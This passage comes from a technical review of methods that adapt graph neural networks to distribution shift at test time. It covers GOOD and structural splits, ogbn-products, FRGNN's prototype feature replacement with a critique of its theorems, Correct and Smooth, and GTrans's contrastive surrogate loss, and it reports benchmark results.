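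The step from b = 0 to b = 0.1 differs from the later ones, though, because it introduces the shift. At b = 0 the features are X₁ alone, so all ten graphs are identical and the network is tested on the graph it was trained on. Even a weight of 0.1 may not be a small change, since most of Cora's original features are 0 and a random network's outputs generally are not.

At high values of b, the original features are also weak. At b = 0.9 they have only a tenth of their strength, and they share columns with the spurious features. The falling curve therefore reflects both a misleading signal and a weaker useful one. A feature correction would have to estimate bX₂ for each node and subtract it. This is harder than the task in the EERM graphs, where X₁ stays intact and a network can in principle do perfectly well by learning to ignore some of the columns.

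### GOOD: covariate and concept splits

In *GOOD*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) aimed to compare covariate shift and concept shift on the same graph, using the same node property. One of their graphs is GOOD-Cora, a larger version of Cora with nearly 20,000 papers and real labels in 70 classes. The property is either word diversity (how many of the dictionary words a paper contains) or degree (the number of its citation links). Gui and colleagues regard both as irrelevant to a paper's class.

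A covariate split ranks the papers by a property, such as word count, and divides the ranking into groups. Training, validation and test papers come from different groups, so a network might train on papers from one end of the ranking and be tested on papers from the other.

In a concept split, the link between the property and the label must change between training and testing. Setting a separate link for each of the 70 classes would be difficult, so Gui and colleagues first sort the classes into two sets, A and B. They then admit each paper to the training data with a probability that depends on its property and its set. Suppose half of the wordy papers belong to A and half to B. If wordy A papers enter the training data with probability 0.9 and wordy B papers with probability 0.1, then 90% of the wordy training papers belong to A. The link is reversed in the test data, so a network that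 has learned to assign wordy papers to A will make mistakes.

The table gives the accuracy of the unadapted GCN. The familiar test papers follow the training distribution and the shifted ones do not.

| Property | Kind of split | Familiar test papers | Shifted test papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word diversity | Covariate | 70.4 | 64.9 |
| Word diversity | Concept | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| Degree | Covariate | 72.3 | 56.3 |
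| Degree | Concept | 68.7 | 60.5 |

The same network scored 69.4% on a random split. A shift in degree lowers accuracy far more than a shift in word diversity, as one might expect for a network that averages over neighbours. But the two columns describe different papers, and some papers are harder to classify whatever the training set. For example, a GCN has little to average for a paper with one citation link. Part of the 16-point gap in the third row may therefore come from the papers themselves rather than from a mismatch with the training data.

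Defences designed for graphs had mixed results. A graph version of Mixup, which trains on blends of two nodes' hidden representations and labels, beat ordinary training on three of the four splits, by up to 3.1 points. EERM had beaten ordinary training on its own versions of Cora and Photo, but here it did so only on the covariate split by degree, with 56.9% against 56.3%. Success on the EERM graphs is evidently a poor guide to performance under shifts that come from selecting real papers. SR-GNN, the method for clustered labels, fell slightly behind ordinary training on the covariate split by word diversity and 1.5 points behind on the one by degree.

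### Can a split be purely covariate or purely concept?

Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues doubt this in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*. They argue that real shifts nearly always combine the two kinds, and that a pure version requires a synthetic graph or synthetic features added to a real one. This is because a pure covariate shift must act on a property unrelated to the label. An experimenter can guarantee that for an invented property, such as a colour assigned at random, but can only assume it for word diversity or degree. The assumption is doubtful because researchers in some fields write longer abstracts or cite more than those in others.

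Gui and colleagues acknowledge part of this point, describing their concept splits as mainly concept shift with some unavoidable covariate shift. Linking word count to class changes which vocabulary appears in long papers, so the distribution of inputs changes too. The splits are still useful for comparing methods, but a result on one of them does not measure performance under a single kind of shift.

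Bazhenov and colleagues give up the distinction and rank nodes by their position in the graph, which works for any graph and keeps the real labels. They use three rankings:

- *Popularity* is ordinary PageRank, in which the random walker jumps back to any node in the graph, not to a fixed seed. The popular nodes are the familiar ones.
- *Locality* is personalised PageRank with the most popular node as the seed. The familiar nodes are those around the seed.
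- *Density* is the share of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. If a node has four neighbours, six links between them are possible, and three actual links give a density of 0.5. The familiar nodes are those with high density.

The nodes in the top half of each ranking are the familiar ones. The training set is 30% of all nodes, drawn at random from that half, and the shifted test set is the bottom 40% of the ranking. The table gives the unadapted GCN's accuracy on familiar test nodes, then on shifted ones. CoraML is another version of Cora, with 2,995 papers.

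| Graph | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 85.8 → 82.4 | 84.5 → 72.1 | 93.3 → 77.3 |
| Citeseer | 72.4 → 72.4 | 77.6 → 57.0 | 73.8 → 67.6 |
| Pubmed | 86.9 → 84.0 | 86.8 → 81.8 | 86.0 → 85.3 |
| Amazon-Computers | 92.4 → 83.2 | 93.0 → 72.6 | 93.1 → 85.7 |
| Amazon-Photo | 95.8 → 87.6 | 93.7 → 64.7 | 94.6 → 91.3 |

The largest loss is 29 points, on Amazon-Photo, where the labels are real product categories. That is 31% of the accuracy on familiar nodes when half of the nodes count as familiar. When Bazhenov and colleagues raised the familiar share to 70%, the relative loss fell to 3%, and at 90% it disappeared. A locality split, like clustered labels, is severe when whole regions of the graph have no labelled nodes. It also changes the mix of classes more than the other two rankings do, so some of the loss probably comes from label shift.

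Under the locality shift, EERM beat the unadapted network by 5 points on Citeseer and 3 on Pubmed, but fell 11 points behind it on each of the two Amazon graphs. Bazhenov and colleagues ran EERM in the GOOD software and the unadapted network in their own, which may explain part of the difference. Still, EERM did poorly on this version of Amazon-Photo after doing well on the one with artificial labels.

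### Best sellers and the rest: ogbn-products

The large Amazon graph ogbn-products, from *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020), has a more natural split. It contains 2.4 million products and 62 million co-purchase edges. The labels are 47 real top-level categories, and the features summarise the words in each product's description. Hu and colleagues rank the products by sales and use the top 8% for training, the next 2% for validation and the other 90% for testing. They chose this split because a company that labels products by hand would probably start with the important ones.

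In their 2020 baselines, GraphSAGE scored 94.1% on the training products, 92.2% on the validation products and 78.5% on the test products. The validation score barely reflects the drop because the validation products are nearly as popular as the training products. Using neighbours clearly helps on this graph, since a network that ignores the edges scored 61.1% on the test products and a GCN scored 75.6%.

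Hu and colleagues also trained GraphSAGE on a random 8% of the products, and it scored 88.2%, 9.7 points higher. This comparison is cleaner than one between familiar and shifted nodes, because the two test sets mostly overlap. About a tenth of the random test set is products from the top 10% by sales. Even if GraphSAGE had classified all of those correctly, it would have needed 86.9% on the rest to average 88.2%. Training on best sellers therefore lowered accuracy on the less popular products by at least 8.4 points.

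The split by sales rank resembles a biased choice of labels, since all the products belong to one graph and no features are altered. But Bazhenov and colleagues found that the neighbours of the training products, the best sellers, are less often linked to each other than those of the test products. Their own split of the same graph by popularity, measured by PageRank, reduced the unadapted GCN's accuracy by only 2.9%. That split used 30% of the products for training instead of 8%, and drew them from the whole upper half of the ranking.

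## FRGNN: replacing the features of labelled nodes

FRGNN replaces the features of nodes whose labels are known with a typical feature vector for their class, and leaves all other features unchanged. Message passing then carries the typical features to unlabelled neighbours, which can change the network's predictions for them. Ding and colleagues designed the method for cases where retraining is too expensive or the network's weights are confidential. It needs the network's predictions but not its weights or gradients, so it could run on a model that the user can only query. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2024) later published it in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* as *FR-GNN*.

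### The algorithm

The method starts from a trained network F, the features X and the adjacency matrix A.

1. Run F on X and A to get the predictions Ŷ, which hold one row of class probabilities per node.
2. Train a small second network M to go the other way, from a node's row of Ŷ to its row of X. Training minimises the squared difference between M(Ŷ) and X over all nodes.
3. For each class c, feed M the one-hot vector y_c, which has a 1 for class c and 0 elsewhere. The output is the class prototype x_c*.
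4. Replace the features of every labelled node with the prototype of its class. Call the new feature matrix X*.
5. Run F again, unchanged, on X* and A, and take its predictions for the unlabelled nodes.

On Cora, M maps 7 probabilities to 1,433 word entries. It cannot recover the words of a particular paper, because many papers with nearly the same predictions contain different words. The output that minimises squared error is the average over those papers. If 60% of the papers that F confidently assigns to reinforcement learning contain the word "agent", the prototype's entry for "agent" should be about 0.6. A prototype is therefore roughly the average word profile of the papers that F classifies most confidently. Because M learns from F's predictions and not from true labels, F's confident mistakes also influence the prototypes.

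Replacing a labelled node's features can correct the prediction for its neighbour. Suppose one feature averages 0.5 for papers of class P and −0.5 for papers of class Q, and a classifier predicts the class from the sign of the neighbourhood average. An unlabelled P paper has the value −1.2, and its three neighbours, also in P, have 0.3 each. The average over all four is −0.075, so the classifier wrongly predicts Q. If one neighbour has a known label and P's prototype is 1, FRGNN replaces that neighbour's 0.3 with 1. The average becomes 0.1, and the classifier predicts P.

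With a two-layer GCN, a paper that has no labelled node within two steps keeps its old prediction.

### A measure of embedding bias

Ding and colleagues divide a graph neural network into message passing, Φ, and a trainable classifier, C. C assigns a class to the output of Φ, the node's embedding. They want each test node's embedding to lie near the embeddings of training nodes in the same class, and they measure the failure to do so by

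D(X) = Σ_c Σᵢ minⱼ ‖Φ(X)ᵢ − Hⱼ‖

where

- i runs over the test nodes of class c, and j over the training nodes of class c.
- Φ(X)ᵢ is the embedding of test node i.
- Hⱼ is the embedding of training node j, computed from the original features.

If the training papers of class P have embeddings 0.2 and 1, a test paper of class P at 1.4 adds 0.4 to D. FRGNN is meant to find features X* with D(X*) ≤ D(X). Computing D requires the test labels, so D can be used for analysis but not as a surrogate loss.

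A lower D does not guarantee better predictions, because D ignores the distance to other classes. If the P paper moves from 1.4 to −0.1, its distance to the nearest P training paper falls from 0.4 to 0.3, but a classifier that uses the sign now puts it in Q. Ding and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the training embedding nearest to any test embedding belongs to the same class. This is a very strong assumption, because if it were true, copying the label of the nearest training embedding would classify every test node correctly.

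### Does replacement move embeddings towards the right prototype?

The theoretical case for FRGNN is that a node's embedding is probably close to the expected embedding of its class (Theorem 1), and that replacing the labelled nodes' features moves this expected embedding closer to the class prototype (Theorem 2).

Both theorems assume that a node's class determines the distributions of its features and of its neighbours' labels. Training and test nodes of the same class then differ only by chance, except perhaps in degree. The theory therefore describes a graph with essentially none of the distribution shift that FRGNN is meant to counter.

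Theorem 1 bounds the probability that an embedding h lies at least t away from its expected value e:

P(‖h − e‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2l · exp(−t² / (2σ² · l · deg · γ²))

Here l is the number of features, σ is the largest value a feature can take, deg is the node's number of neighbours and γ is the largest edge weight. The bound rests on a sound idea, that averages vary less than single values, but it is too loose to be informative on Cora. A typical paper there has four neighbours and edge weights of 1/5, so l = 1,433, σ = 1, deg = 4 and γ = 1/5. The largest possible distance between two vectors of 1,433 entries between 0 and 1 is about 37.9. Even at that distance, the right-hand side is about 126, while a probability can be at most 1.

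Theorem 2 depends on a lemma about averages, Lemma 2, which contains an error. Suppose that n values have mean μ, that b replaces m of them, and that the values left in place still have mean μ. The new mean is

μ′ = ((n − m)μ + mb) / n

and subtracting b from both sides gives

μ′ − b = (1 − m/n)(μ − b)

The distance to b therefore shrinks by m/n times the original distance. Ding and colleagues mistakenly print m instead of m/n. If two of ten zeros become ones, the mean rises from 0 to 0.2, and its distance to 1 shrinks by 0.2. Under the printed lemma, it would shrink by at least 2, twice the original distance. They also allow the sum of the remaining values to be off by up to ε, in which case the distance shrinks by at least (m/n)‖μ − b‖ − ε/n. The appendix headed "Proof of Lemma 2" contains a proof of Theorem 1.

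This mistake is easy to repair, and Theorem 2 only needs the distance not to grow. The lemma also replaces every value with the same b, which is a more serious problem because a real neighbourhood can contain several classes, each with its own prototype.

Take the classes P and Q again, with means of 0.5 and −0.5 and prototypes of 1 and −1, and suppose that FRGNN replaces 20% of the nodes in each class. The average value in class P becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and in class Q it becomes −0.6. If a share q of a P node's neighbours belong to P, the expected average over its neighbours changes from

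0.5q − 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5(2q − 1) to 0.6(2q − 1)

With q = 0.9, the value rises from 0.40 to 0.48, towards the correct prototype. With q = 0.5, it stays at 0. With q = 0.3, it falls from −0.20 to −0.24, so its distance to P's prototype grows from 1.20 to 1.24. Theorem 2 is therefore false without a condition on the neighbours' classes, which in this example is q ≥ 0.5. With seven equally spaced classes, and the remaining neighbours spread evenly over the other six, the threshold would be 1/7.

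The replacement also leaves the sign of the expected average unchanged for every q. In this example, FRGNN can therefore correct only nodes that random variation has put on the wrong side, like the paper with the unusual value of −1.2. It strengthens the neighbours' signal and reduces its noise, but cannot reverse a signal that points to the wrong class.

The algorithm also does not remove a shift shared by all nodes. If every feature in the test graph had risen by 0.4, M would learn from the raised features, and the prototypes would also be about 0.4 too high.

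### Are the prototypes classified correctly?

Ding and colleagues define a prototype as a vector h to which the classifier C assigns the right class with near certainty, so that ‖C(h) − y_c‖ is small. Theorem 3 is supposed to show that M's outputs are prototypes whenever M(Ŷ) is close to X.

By Lemma 3, a network with ReLU units gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The proof relies on the converse, that similar outputs come from similar inputs. ReLU itself is a counterexample, since it turns both −1 and −100 into 0. The premise is also unrealistic, because M would have to reproduce the words of individual papers from a few probabilities.

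Even a corrected proof would have to deal with a mismatch between features and embeddings. C receives embeddings, which are features after message passing, while FRGNN writes its prototypes into X, before message passing. In SGC, the simplified GCN, features and embeddings are at least the same kind of vector, because all the averaging comes before the trained weights. Kipf and Welling's GCN applies trained weights and a ReLU between its two rounds of averaging, and has no single point that separates Φ from C.

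In *Control the GNN*, a follow-up from largely the same group, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that FRGNN does not guarantee that the network will assign a prototype to its own class. They keep the replacement step but generate the prototypes with a different network, the controller, which they train together with a Lyapunov function V. V is zero when the prediction equals the label and positive otherwise. A solver searches for predictions from which V would rise and adds them to the training data.

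The convergence theorem assumes only that V never rises, but its conclusion, that the predictions converge to the label, requires V to fall. If V is the squared distance to the label, a controller that left every prediction unchanged would meet the assumption without bringing any prediction closer. Even if the theorem held, it would cover only the prototypes, not the predictions for unlabelled nodes, because the controller receives a known label as its target.

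The method may still be useful even though its proof is faulty. Running the network on a prototype is an easy way to check whether the prototype gets the right class, and experiments can test whether replacing the labelled nodes' features helps the unlabelled nodes.

### Results with clustered and random labels

To test FRGNN under distribution shift, Ding and colleagues chose the training labels with Zhu and colleagues' PageRank sampler and averaged each score over 100 runs. They also report results for 20 randomly chosen labels per class, using 10 splits with 10 initialisations each. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the GCN with and without FRGNN.

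| Graph | Clustered labels | Gain | Random labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 69.24 → 74.12 | 4.9 | 79.25 → 84.07 | 4.8 |
| Citeseer | 62.23 → 63.47 | 1.2 | 67.26 → 73.44 | 6.2 |
| Pubmed | 62.93 → 65.79 | 2.9 | 74.59 → 75.89 | 1.3 |
| ogb-arxiv | 65.84 → 67.35 | 1.5 | – | – |

FRGNN improved the GCN in all seven comparisons. With random labels, it also improved GAT and GraphSAGE, by nearly 6 points on Cora, about 8 on Citeseer and about 1 on Pubmed.

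Most of FRGNN's benefit on Cora and Citeseer probably comes from something that is useful with or without a shift, most likely the label information that the prototypes carry. If FRGNN worked mainly by countering the shift, it should help more when the labels are clustered than when they are random. This is true only on Pubmed. The gain on Cora is about the same in both cases, and the gain on Citeseer is five times as large with random labels.

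Ding and colleagues also compared FRGNN with methods that change how the network is trained. With random labels, the best FRGNN version beat all the alternatives by 3.8 points on Cora and 2.3 points on Citeseer. On Pubmed, it scored 76.1%, behind WT-AWP at 76.9%, although WT-AWP's scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. WT-AWP trains the network to withstand small worst-case changes to its weights. For clustered labels, the paper's remark about WT-AWP on Pubmed contradicts its table.

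To find out which nodes benefit, Ding and colleagues sorted Cora's misclassified nodes by their share of same-class neighbours and added up the counts from ten runs. FRGNN greatly reduced errors among nodes with a high share, and these nodes accounted for most of the improvement. It did little for nodes with a low share. This pattern is what we would expect from the example with P and Q, and it means that FRGNN depends on homophily in the test graph.

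### One class at a time on the Amazon graphs

Ding and colleagues experimented only on citation graphs. Yang and colleagues later ran FRGNN on Amazon-Photo and Amazon-Computers as a baseline for their controller, but they used a reduced form that replaces the features of only one class. They used clustered labels, compressed the features of every graph to 20 numbers per node because their solver could not handle more, and averaged over ten runs. The backbone in the table is SGC.

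| Graph | Unadapted SGC | FRGNN, one class | Controller, one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 64.36 | 64.89 | 67.22 |
| Citeseer | 60.46 | 60.97 | 62.54 |
| Pubmed | 50.68 | 51.27 | 52.90 |
| Amazon-Photo | 83.69 | 84.73 | 84.96 |
| Amazon-Computers | 69.35 | 69.28 | 70.64 |

On the citation graphs, FRGNN gained 0.5 or 0.6 points, which is small next to standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. The one-point gain on Amazon-Photo is more convincing, because the scores there varied by less than 0.4 points. FRGNN made no difference on Amazon-Computers.

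These results are weak evidence about the full method. Amazon-Photo has eight categories and Amazon-Computers has ten, so most labelled products kept their original features. Replacing the features of labelled products in every category might help more, but the gain may be smaller than on Cora, because averaging over thirty or more neighbours already removes much of the noise and gives any one labelled neighbour little weight.

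### How many labels the network receives

FRGNN gives all labelled nodes in a class the same feature row, the class prototype, so their features reveal their labels. It therefore both corrects features and supplies known labels as inputs, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Ding and colleagues describe only the training labels as known, but their implementation also replaces the features of the 500 validation nodes with the prototypes of their true classes. As a result, 640 of the 2,708 nodes in Cora (24%) carry label information at test time, as do 560 of the 19,717 nodes in Pubmed (3%).

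The effect on a small graph is large. If the labelled nodes were spread at random, a Cora paper with four neighbours would have a 19% chance of at least one labelled neighbour with only the 140 training labels, and 66% with the validation labels added. For a Pubmed paper with 4.5 neighbours, the chance would rise from about 1% to 12%. This fits the results with random labels, where Cora and Citeseer gained much more than Pubmed. Ding and colleagues attribute Pubmed's smaller gain to its low share of labelled nodes. The results with clustered labels fit less well, since Pubmed gained more than Citeseer.

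The validation nodes may matter even more when the training labels are clustered. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, the sampler does not choose the validation nodes, so they can lie in regions where the training set has no labels. Replacing their features with prototypes would fill those gaps without correcting the network's bias.

The unadapted networks did not have this information at prediction time, because a GCN or GAT uses labels only during training, to fit its weights and choose settings. The augmentation methods in the comparison with random labels, such as GAUG and KDGA, also modify training. Part of FRGNN's lead over these methods may therefore come from 500 extra labels. Testing a version of FRGNN that overwrites only the training nodes would show how large that part is.

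*Training-free Graph Neural Networks and the Power of Labels as Features* (Sato, 2024) argues that using known labels as inputs is legitimate in transductive testing, where those labels are given as part of the problem, and proves that it lets a network do things it otherwise cannot. The proof uses four nodes in a ring, all with the same features. Nodes 1 and 2 have known labels, and nodes 3 and 4 do not. An ordinary graph neural network must give nodes 3 and 4 the same prediction, because their features and surroundings are identical. Label propagation can tell them apart, because node 4 is next to node 1 and node 3 is next to node 2. A random walk from node 4 reaches node 1 before node 2 with probability 2/3. FRGNN would also separate the two nodes if the prototypes differ.

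Sato also built a network whose starting weights imitate label propagation. With 20 labels per class and no training, a three-layer version scored 60.0% on Cora and 73.0% on Amazon-Computers, compared with 16.3% and 2.3% for an untrained GCN.

A network that receives labels as input during training can learn to simply copy a node's own label. Sato prevents this by hiding the labels of the nodes used to compute the loss at each training step. FRGNN avoids the problem by adding the prototypes only after training, but the network therefore never learns how much weight to give a labelled neighbour. Once the validation nodes carry prototypes of their own classes, accuracy on them is also a poor guide to accuracy on unlabelled nodes, so it should not be used to choose settings for M.

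### Label propagation and Correct and Smooth

Because FRGNN uses known labels at test time, a fair comparison should include other methods that do the same. The simplest is label propagation. *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2020) reports that label propagation scored 86.5% on Cora with 60% of the nodes labelled for training, slightly more than the paper's GCN at 85.8%. The GCN did better on Citeseer (73.7% against 70.6%) and Pubmed (88.1% against 83.7%).

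Their own method, Correct and Smooth, combines label propagation with a predictor that uses the features, such as a small neural network that ignores the edges. It works in three stages:

1. Train the predictor on the labelled nodes and compute class probabilities for every node.
2. Find the predictor's errors on the labelled nodes, spread them along the edges, and correct the other nodes' probabilities accordingly.
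3. Set the labelled nodes to their true labels and spread the resulting values along the edges once more.

Both rounds of spreading can use the same update,

E ← (1 − α)E₀ + αSE

where E₀ holds the starting values, S is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-loops, and α sets how far the values travel. Suppose that the predictor gives a labelled P paper a probability of only 0.3 for class P. Its error is 0.7. If the spreading and rescaling pass 0.2 of this to an unlabelled neighbour with a probability of 0.4, the neighbour's probability rises to 0.6.

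Like FRGNN, Correct and Smooth relies on linked nodes having similar labels, and it also relies on them having similar prediction errors. FRGNN puts the labels into the input features, so their effect depends on how the frozen network processes them. Their effect is easier to trace in Correct and Smooth, which adds them to the output.

On ogbn-products, the large Amazon graph, the neural network without edges scored 63.4%, and Correct and Smooth raised this to 84.2%. When Huang and colleagues smoothed the predictions over the graph without using labels in that step, the score was 80.3%. Most of the gain thus came from the edges, and using labels directly added about 4 points. On ogbn-arxiv, the same comparison gave 72.5% without labels and 72.6% with them, so known labels do not always add much when a method already uses the graph well.

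Huang and colleagues reported results both with and without the validation labels. They see no reason to withhold these labels at test time if they help, but their main comparison uses only training labels because graph neural networks usually train on those alone. Adding the validation labels raised the best score from 89.1% to 89.8% on Cora and by 0.2 points or less on Citeseer and Pubmed. The increase would probably be larger in FRGNN's setting, because FRGNN adds 500 validation labels to 140 training labels on Cora, while Huang and colleagues added one validation label for every three training labels.

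Correct and Smooth can also start from the predictions of a trained graph neural network. It raised a GAT's accuracy on ogb-arxiv from 73.6% to 73.9%. When used this way, it is the natural baseline for FRGNN because, like FRGNN, it does not change the network's weights and needs only predictions, edges and known labels. Comparing the two methods on Cora, with the same frozen GCN and the same 640 labels, would show whether writing prototypes into the features gains anything over spreading the labels.

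## GTrans: optimising the test graph without labels

FRGNN needs labelled nodes in the test graph, and the eight shifted test graphs in the EERM versions of Cora and Amazon-Photo have none. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced GTrans for this harder setting in *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation*, presented at ICLR in 2023. GTrans freezes a trained network and uses gradient descent to change the test graph's features and edges. Since it cannot measure classification error on unlabelled nodes, it minimises a surrogate loss, and its success depends on how closely that loss follows the true classification loss.

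### Changing features and deleting edges

GTrans adds a matrix ΔX to the features and flips some entries of the adjacency matrix:

X′ = X + ΔX, A′ = A ⊕ ΔA

ΔX has one number for every feature of every node, or nearly 3.9 million for Cora's original features. ΔA consists of 0s and 1s, and ⊕ means that a 1 reverses the matching entry of A, deleting an existing edge or adding a missing one. Cora has more than 7 million pairs of nodes, so Jin and colleagues allow flips only where an edge already exists, which means GTrans can delete edges but not add them. A budget B also limits the number of flips. In the experiments on distribution shift, the limit is between 0.5% and 5% of the edges. On Cora, 5% is about 264 edges.

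Gradient descent cannot work directly on 0s and 1s, so the entries of ΔA may take any value from 0 to 1 during the optimisation. An entry of 0.3 leaves its edge with a weight of 0.7. Each update of ΔA is a step of projected gradient descent:

1. Move every entry a little in the direction that lowers the surrogate loss.
2. Raise negative entries to 0 and lower entries above 1 to 1.
3. If the total now exceeds B, go back to the values from step 1, subtract the same amount γ from each, and repeat step 2. Choose γ so that the total equals B.

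Suppose B is 1 and three edges have the values 0.9, 0.6 and −0.2 after step 1. Step 2 gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 1.5. Subtracting γ = 0.25 gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 1. When the optimisation ends, GTrans keeps each edge with probability one minus its value, here 0.35, 0.65 and 1. It draws several graphs this way and uses the one with the lowest surrogate loss.

ΔX and ΔA both start at zero. GTrans updates ΔX four times, then ΔA once, and stops after 5 or 10 updates in total. It recomputes the loss through the frozen network each time. On the largest test graph of each dataset, GTrans took 0.3 seconds for Cora and 0.5 for Photo, while EERM, which retrains the network, took 26 and 396 seconds.

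Jin and colleagues set no limit on ΔX, but their settings keep it small. Adam, the optimiser they use, moves each number by roughly the learning rate or less per update. The highest learning rate they tried for features under distribution shift was 0.005, so eight updates can change a feature by about 0.04 at most. Together, such small changes can still have a large effect. If 1,433 features each change by 0.04, each has a weight of size 0.05, and all the changes move the weighted sum in the same direction, the sum moves by 2.9. GTrans therefore probably makes many small changes in directions to which the network is sensitive, rather than restoring the features that a node would have had in the training environment.

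### The contrastive surrogate loss

The loss compares each node's representation with two altered versions of it:

L = Σᵢ (1 − cos(ẑᵢ, zᵢ)) − Σᵢ (1 − cos(z̃ᵢ, zᵢ))

where

- zᵢ is the representation of node i in the network's second-to-last layer.
- ẑᵢ is its representation after random deletion of half the edges.
- z̃ᵢ is its representation after shuffling the features among the nodes, so that node i usually has another node's features.
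- cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

If a node's representation has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its edge-dropped version and 0.3 with its shuffled version, the node contributes (1 − 0.9) − (1 − 0.3) = −0.6 to the loss.

The edge-dropped version forms a *positive pair* with the original, and GTrans makes the two more alike. This favours representations that do not depend on a few particular edges. Suppose a node has the value 1 and its neighbours have 1, 1 and −3. The average over all four is 0, but it rises to 1 without the edge to the −3 neighbour. Bringing that neighbour's value closer to the others, or deleting the edge, makes the average more stable.

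The shuffled version forms a *negative pair* with the original, and GTrans makes the two less alike. Without negative pairs, GTrans could minimise the loss by giving every node the same representation, and the network could no longer tell the classes apart. When the loss includes negative pairs, identical representations give a loss of 0 per node, which is worse than the −0.6 in the example.

Many contrastive methods pass the representations through an extra trained network before comparing them. GTrans compares the representations directly, so it can work with a graph neural network that someone else has already trained.

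Theorem 2 in the paper states that making each positive pair more alike approximately gathers the nodes of each class into a tight cluster. The proof treats the edge-dropped version of a node as a new node drawn independently from the same class. This is unrealistic, because the node keeps its own features and about half its edges. If two nodes in the same class had representations at right angles, and neither changed when edges were dropped, their positive pairs would match perfectly but the class would not be clustered.

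Jin and colleagues checked a weaker assumption, that dropping edges leaves the average representation of each class nearly unchanged. On one Cora graph, the mean differences were at most 0.024. But the averages would also stay the same in the example with two papers at right angles. The theorem also assumes that the classes are the same size, which the procedure for making the EERM graphs does not ensure.

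### When does lowering the surrogate loss help?

Theorem 1 gives a condition under which a step that lowers the surrogate loss also lowers the classification loss. It uses the gradients of the two losses with respect to the test graph, g_c for classification and g_s for the surrogate. Their correlation ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. M is an upper bound on the curvature of the classification loss, which is how fast its gradient can change. If ρ is positive and the step size ε satisfies

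ε < 2ρ‖g_c‖ / (M‖g_s‖)

then one step of gradient descent on the surrogate loss lowers the classification loss. The proof expands the classification loss around the current graph and shows that

change in classification loss ≤ −ερ‖g_c‖‖g_s‖ + ½ε²M‖g_s‖²

If the gradients have length 1, their correlation is 0.6 and M = 2, the right-hand side is −0.6ε + ε², which is negative for any step size ε between 0 and 0.6. The guaranteed reduction in classification loss is largest at ε = 0.3, where it is 0.09.

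With a correlation of −0.6, the guarantee no longer holds. The same bound on curvature implies that the classification loss rises by at least 0.6ε − ε², which is positive for every step below 0.6. A step of 0.1 raises it by at least 0.05. Taking smaller steps does not prevent the rise, because they still move in a direction that increases the loss.

A correlation ρ barely above zero is also of little use, because the best guaranteed improvement is proportional to ρ². If the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.01, the improvement falls from 0.09 to 0.000025.

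The theorem covers one step of ordinary gradient descent, and the correlation can change after every step. GTrans takes several steps with Adam, which changes the gradient's direction by rescaling each entry separately. A lower classification loss does not always mean higher accuracy, because the loss also falls when correct predictions become more confident.

The main practical difficulty is that computing ρ requires the test labels. Jin and colleagues used the labels to plot ρ afterwards for one Cora test graph. The classification loss generally fell while ρ was positive. When they used the entropy of the predictions as the surrogate, ρ became negative partway through the optimisation and the classification loss began to rise, which they could not have detected without the labels.

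On their code page, *Implementation of "Empowering Graph Neural Networks with Test-Time Graph Transformation"* (2023), Jin and colleagues warn that GTrans "requires careful tuning skills" and recommend a small learning rate and few updates. For a new dataset, they advise tuning on the validation set first. So although GTrans uses no test labels, in practice it needs a labelled validation graph that resembles the test graph.

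That resemblance can be poor. On ogb-arxiv, Jin and colleagues trained on papers from before 2011, validated on those from 2011–2014 and tested on three later periods. GTrans raised a GCN's accuracy by 0.5 points on the validation papers and by 2.7 to 3.2 points on the test papers. The validation papers had shifted much less, with a central moment discrepancy of 2.5, compared with 10 to 21 for the test papers. A user who looked only at the validation score would have seen little reason to use GTrans.

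### Evidence on gradient correlation from other methods

The idea behind Theorem 1 comes from work on adapting weights. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, proved a similar result for smooth, convex losses. They trained a network both to classify images and to predict how far an image had been rotated. At test time, they updated the weights shared by the two tasks using the rotation task, which needs no human labels. Although the network's losses were not convex, the inner product of the two tasks' gradients strongly predicted the improvement in error across 75 test sets of corrupted images, with a correlation of 0.93.

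Finding a suitable task for graphs seems to be harder. In *T3R*, Truong, Lazovik and Degeler (2026) tested 12 self-supervised losses on graphs of water-supply networks, where the main task was to predict the network's next state. Eleven had gradient correlations between −0.01 and 0.02. The exception, a task in which the model fills in hidden node features, had a correlation of 0.12, and one update of the weights reduced the prediction error by 31%.

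Hiding edge features had a positive correlation of 0.008, yet one update increased the error by nearly 5%. This shows that a small positive correlation on training data is a poor basis for choosing a surrogate. It does not contradict the theorems, because Truong and colleagues averaged the correlations over training, and the values on the test graphs may have been different.

One of the 12 losses resembles the positive-pair part of GTrans's loss, since it penalises the squared difference between a node's representations in the original graph and an altered one. It had a correlation of −0.0003 and left the error almost unchanged. GTrans also uses negative pairs and changes the data instead of the weights, so its loss may do better, but it may not suit a new kind of graph.

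### Results on the EERM versions of Cora and Photo

Jin and colleagues tested GTrans with four backbones, GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GPR, and ran each experiment ten times. GPR is related to APPNP and learns how much weight to give each propagation step. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight test graphs. Tent cannot run on GPR because GPR has no batch normalisation.

| Backbone and graph | Unadapted | Tent | EERM | GTrans |
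|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 91.59 | 91.87 | 87.21 | 94.66 |
| GCN, Photo | 93.79 | 94.03 | 94.05 | 94.13 |
| GraphSAGE, Cora | 99.67 | 99.80 | 98.77 | 99.45 |
| GraphSAGE, Photo | 95.09 | 95.72 | 95.57 | 96.91 |
| GAT, Cora | 94.81 | 95.91 | 85.00 | 96.37 |
| GAT, Photo | 96.30 | 95.99 | 95.57 | 96.67 |
| GPR, Cora | 93.00 | – | 88.82 | 93.05 |
| GPR, Photo | 91.87 | – | 90.78 | 91.93 |

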